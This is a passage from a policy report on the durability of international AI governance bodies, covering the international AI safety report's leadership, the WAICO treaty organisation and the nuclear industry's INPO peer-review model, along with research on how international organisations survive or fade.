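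Bengio has chaired every edition and would be harder to replace. A successor would inherit the mandate, the secretariat and the contact list, but not the reputation that helps persuade busy researchers to contribute and rival governments to accept a summary they dislike. The governments don't seem to have published rules on how long a chair serves or who takes over in an emergency.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has such rules. Its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, resigned suddenly in February 2015. One of the elected vice-chairs, Ismail El Gizouli, became acting chair, and member governments elected Hoesung Lee that October. It helped that the panel had finished its last major assessment a few months earlier, but it also already had a procedure to follow. An easy precaution for the AI report would be to appoint a deputy chair from another continent who helps lead one edition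 before taking over.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms under two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel may compete with Bengio's report for experts and attention, but if the report ended, governments could still get a scientific summary from the panel.

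The report's clearest loss so far was the support of the United States, which backed the first edition but declined to back the second, TIME reported in February 2026. The chair and the secretariat were the same, but the American government had changed. The report still came out because it did not need every government's approval.

### A treaty organisation in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has the strongest legal design of the international AI bodies. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan.

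Like a statute, a treaty binds officials who never agreed to it, and a country that wants to leave normally has to give formal notice. Most countries have to approve a treaty at home after signing it, which takes time.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 July | 29 countries sign |
| 31 July | Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sign |
| By 10 November | China becomes the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement |
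| 18 November | Russia's government announces its acceptance |
| 26 November | A Russian report gives this as the date the agreement takes effect |

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported the 31 July signatures in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes reported the Chinese approval in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) and described the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational.

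The last date in the table is doubtful. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement and the Russian government's decree accepting it, and Klerk.ru may have confused the two. Eight days earlier, Vesti.ru (2026) had reported only that Russia would notify China of its acceptance. It is therefore unclear whether the treaty was in force by the end of November.

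The Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that delegates had held a first summit in Beijing. The article lists Iran among the countries that signed on 16 July but also says that Iran agreed to join in August, so its dates are unreliable. Even if the summit took place, it would show only that members had met. Nothing suggests that WAICO has tested a model or passed on a warning about one.

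It may never do much of that, because its members seem to want other things. Chinese officials stress practical partnerships and help for developing countries, and Iran's delegates asked for affordable access to models and computing power. These aims are reasonable and could give poorer members a strong reason to stay, but they differ from the testing and incident-sharing that cooperation with frontier developers depends on.

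Treaty law can keep member countries committed, but it doesn't bind countries that never signed. No G7 or EU country joined WAICO in July, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. Most of the leading AI developers are American. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington has urged the United States to join, and describes WAICO as a competitor to an American initiative on AI and chip supply chains.

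WAICO also depends heavily on one government. China proposed it, hosts it and holds the official copy of the treaty. China will also run it for now, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The organisation would probably survive if any Chinese official left. It would be in much more danger if the Chinese government lost interest, at least until other members pay a substantial share of the costs and fill some of the senior posts.

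### The nuclear industry's institute

None of these AI bodies is more than four years old. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has lasted more than 45 years, in an industry whose companies also feared accidents, regulators and each other's mistakes.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards. By December, American electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a reactor joined. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because the companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them.

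INPO mainly reviews plants. About every two years, a team spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching operators, checking maintenance and interviewing staff. The team includes INPO employees and "peers", experienced people from other companies' plants who know what good work looks like and are hard to fool. The team reports privately to the company, which has to respond with a plan. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

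INPO doesn't publish its ratings, but they put pressure on chief executives because their peers see them. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives each company's result by name. An executive who might have ignored a technical report then had to explain a poor rating to peers whose opinion he had to respect. Companies also have a financial reason to care about their ratings, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry-owned insurer, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

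Many of INPO's staff are on loan from the companies it reviews, usually for a year or two. The loans keep the institute's knowledge up to date, and each person returns with contacts at other companies and a habit of noticing the faults that reviewers look for. Permanent staff keep the methods and records consistent. However, a reviewer on loan may go easy on a company that might later review or hire them.

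INPO soon lost its founding chief. Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral and the first commander of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*, ran it until 1984, and Zack Pate then led it until 1998. The reviews, ratings and meetings of chief executives continued under Pate and his successors, which makes INPO one of the better examples of a body that outlasted its first leader. INPO had an advantage in finding successors that AI testing lacks, because the nuclear Navy had trained thousands of people in the same strict habits, including Pate and several later chiefs.

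Safety and reliability improved a great deal in INPO's first two decades. In 1980 American reactors produced less than 60% of what they could have produced by running constantly at full power. By the early 2000s they produced about 90%. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which happen when a problem triggers a reactor's protection system, fell from about seven a year per reactor to fewer than one.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every company joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Operators also gained experience, and some of the later rise in output had commercial causes. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that reactors' operating performance rose by about 10% after deregulation and the consolidation of ownership.

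The most serious rival explanation is federal regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down. The NRC tightened its rules and inspections after Three Mile Island, as INPO began work, so their effects cannot be separated in the national figures.

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, is a more informative case. According to Rees, INPO had criticised its management for years, and senior executives did little in response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 Pate sent the company's board a damning assessment of its corporate management, and the chairman and president both left that year.

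INPO's private pressure alone therefore failed against a determined company. It probably shaped what followed, because the NRC could close the plant but was less able than INPO to tell a board that its chairman was at fault. Rees likewise thinks that INPO's authority depends partly on the regulator. An executive who knows that the NRC may act has a good reason to listen to INPO first.

The American chemical industry shows what can happen without that pressure. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that its members had to join. The programme had staff, codes of practice and fees, but at first no outside checks and no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies and found that members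 were reducing their pollution more slowly. Companies with worse records may have been keener to join, which complicates the comparison, but it gives no sign that membership helped.

INPO could also miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors had both visited the plant while the damage was growing. A standing body can run its procedures for decades and still overlook a problem that nobody has told it to look for.

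| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Fees from every company that runs a reactor | Fees from member companies | Each member's own budget |
| Authority | Reviews and rates members' plants | Runs a voluntary channel for information | Organises tests that members agree on |
| What a member risks by ignoring it | Higher premiums, embarrassment in front of peers, trouble with the regulator | Missing other companies' warnings | Less influence over testing methods |

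The Forum could copy some of this by borrowing engineers from its members for a year and having mixed teams review how each company secures its models or handles incidents. It could also show the results once a year to all the chief executives, who can overrule a safety team.

Competition is the main obstacle. In INPO's early years most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so a plant manager in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Illinois how to avoid a shutdown. AI developers sell to the same customers and hire each other's researchers, and a visiting reviewer could learn things worth billions of dollars. It would be sensible to start with reviews of security or emergency planning, which would reveal less about how a company trains its models than reviews of the models themselves.

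A reviewer also needs the backing of a regulator like the NRC. The EU AI Office can fine developers, and Illinois will require audits from 2028, but neither can yet back reviews across a whole industry. Insurance could help if developers found it hard to operate without cover and insurers used the reviews to set prices.

### How long international organisations last

INPO is famous because it worked, so it is a poor guide to how standing bodies usually turn out. Political scientists have studied large numbers of international organisations, including many that hardly anyone remembers.

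*Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Julia Gray, 2018) sorts international economic organisations, such as regional trade blocs, by whether they still operate and still make progress on what their members created them to do. "Zombies" still operate to some degree but make no such progress.

| State of the organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| Alive and working | About 52% |
| Zombie | About 38% |
| Essentially dead | About 10% |

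Roughly two in five of the organisations that weren't dead were zombies. Such organisations normally have a secretariat, so if a secretariat were enough to keep cooperation going in substance, this share should be far smaller. Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if they could attract talented staff and had some freedom to make policy. This is an association, and the causation may partly run the other way, since good people prefer to work for organisations that are already doing something. Trade blocs also differ from AI bodies in many ways, so the 38% figure is not a forecast for the network of institutes.

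Many international organisations also formally cease to exist. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) finds that this happened to more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2015. Governments dissolve some and merge others or replace them with a successor, while a few stop functioning. A death on this count may therefore be harmless, as when the League of Nations handed its buildings and some of its work to the United Nations in 1946.

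In a follow-up study in 2021, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that outside shocks, such as wars, were a leading immediate cause of organisations ceasing to exist. Organisations were more likely to end if they were new, had few members or lacked a central structure. The network of AI institutes has all three weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum has a central staff but is also new and has few members. However, it is an industry body, and the study covers only intergovernmental organisations. In another 2021 study, Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra found that organisations with larger secretariats tended to last longer, though successful organisations can also afford to hire more people.

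A secretariat therefore seems to improve an organisation's odds of survival, but it guarantees neither survival nor useful work. An organisation can even outlast most of its useful work, because its staff depend on it for their jobs and have good reason to keep it open. The Western European Union, a defence organisation, passed most of its practical work to the European Union around 2000, but it kept a small secretariat in Brussels and a parliamentary assembly in Paris until its members closed it in 2011.

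AI governance already shows signs of this gap between having an organisation and doing the work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries' preparations for AI risks, using public information up to August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, and worse on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Exchanging information across borders and practising for emergencies were among the clearest gaps. The study would miss secret arrangements, and new institutions may just need more time.

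Members can make this kind of drift harder by tying a body's funding to its work. A network of institutes could, for example, fund its secretariat for three years at a time and renew the funding only after an outsider had counted the joint tests, the warnings passed on and the members who had taken part. This would protect the secretariat from a single bad budget or a change of minister, and its staff would know that they had to do more than hold annual meetings and update the branding to keep their jobs.
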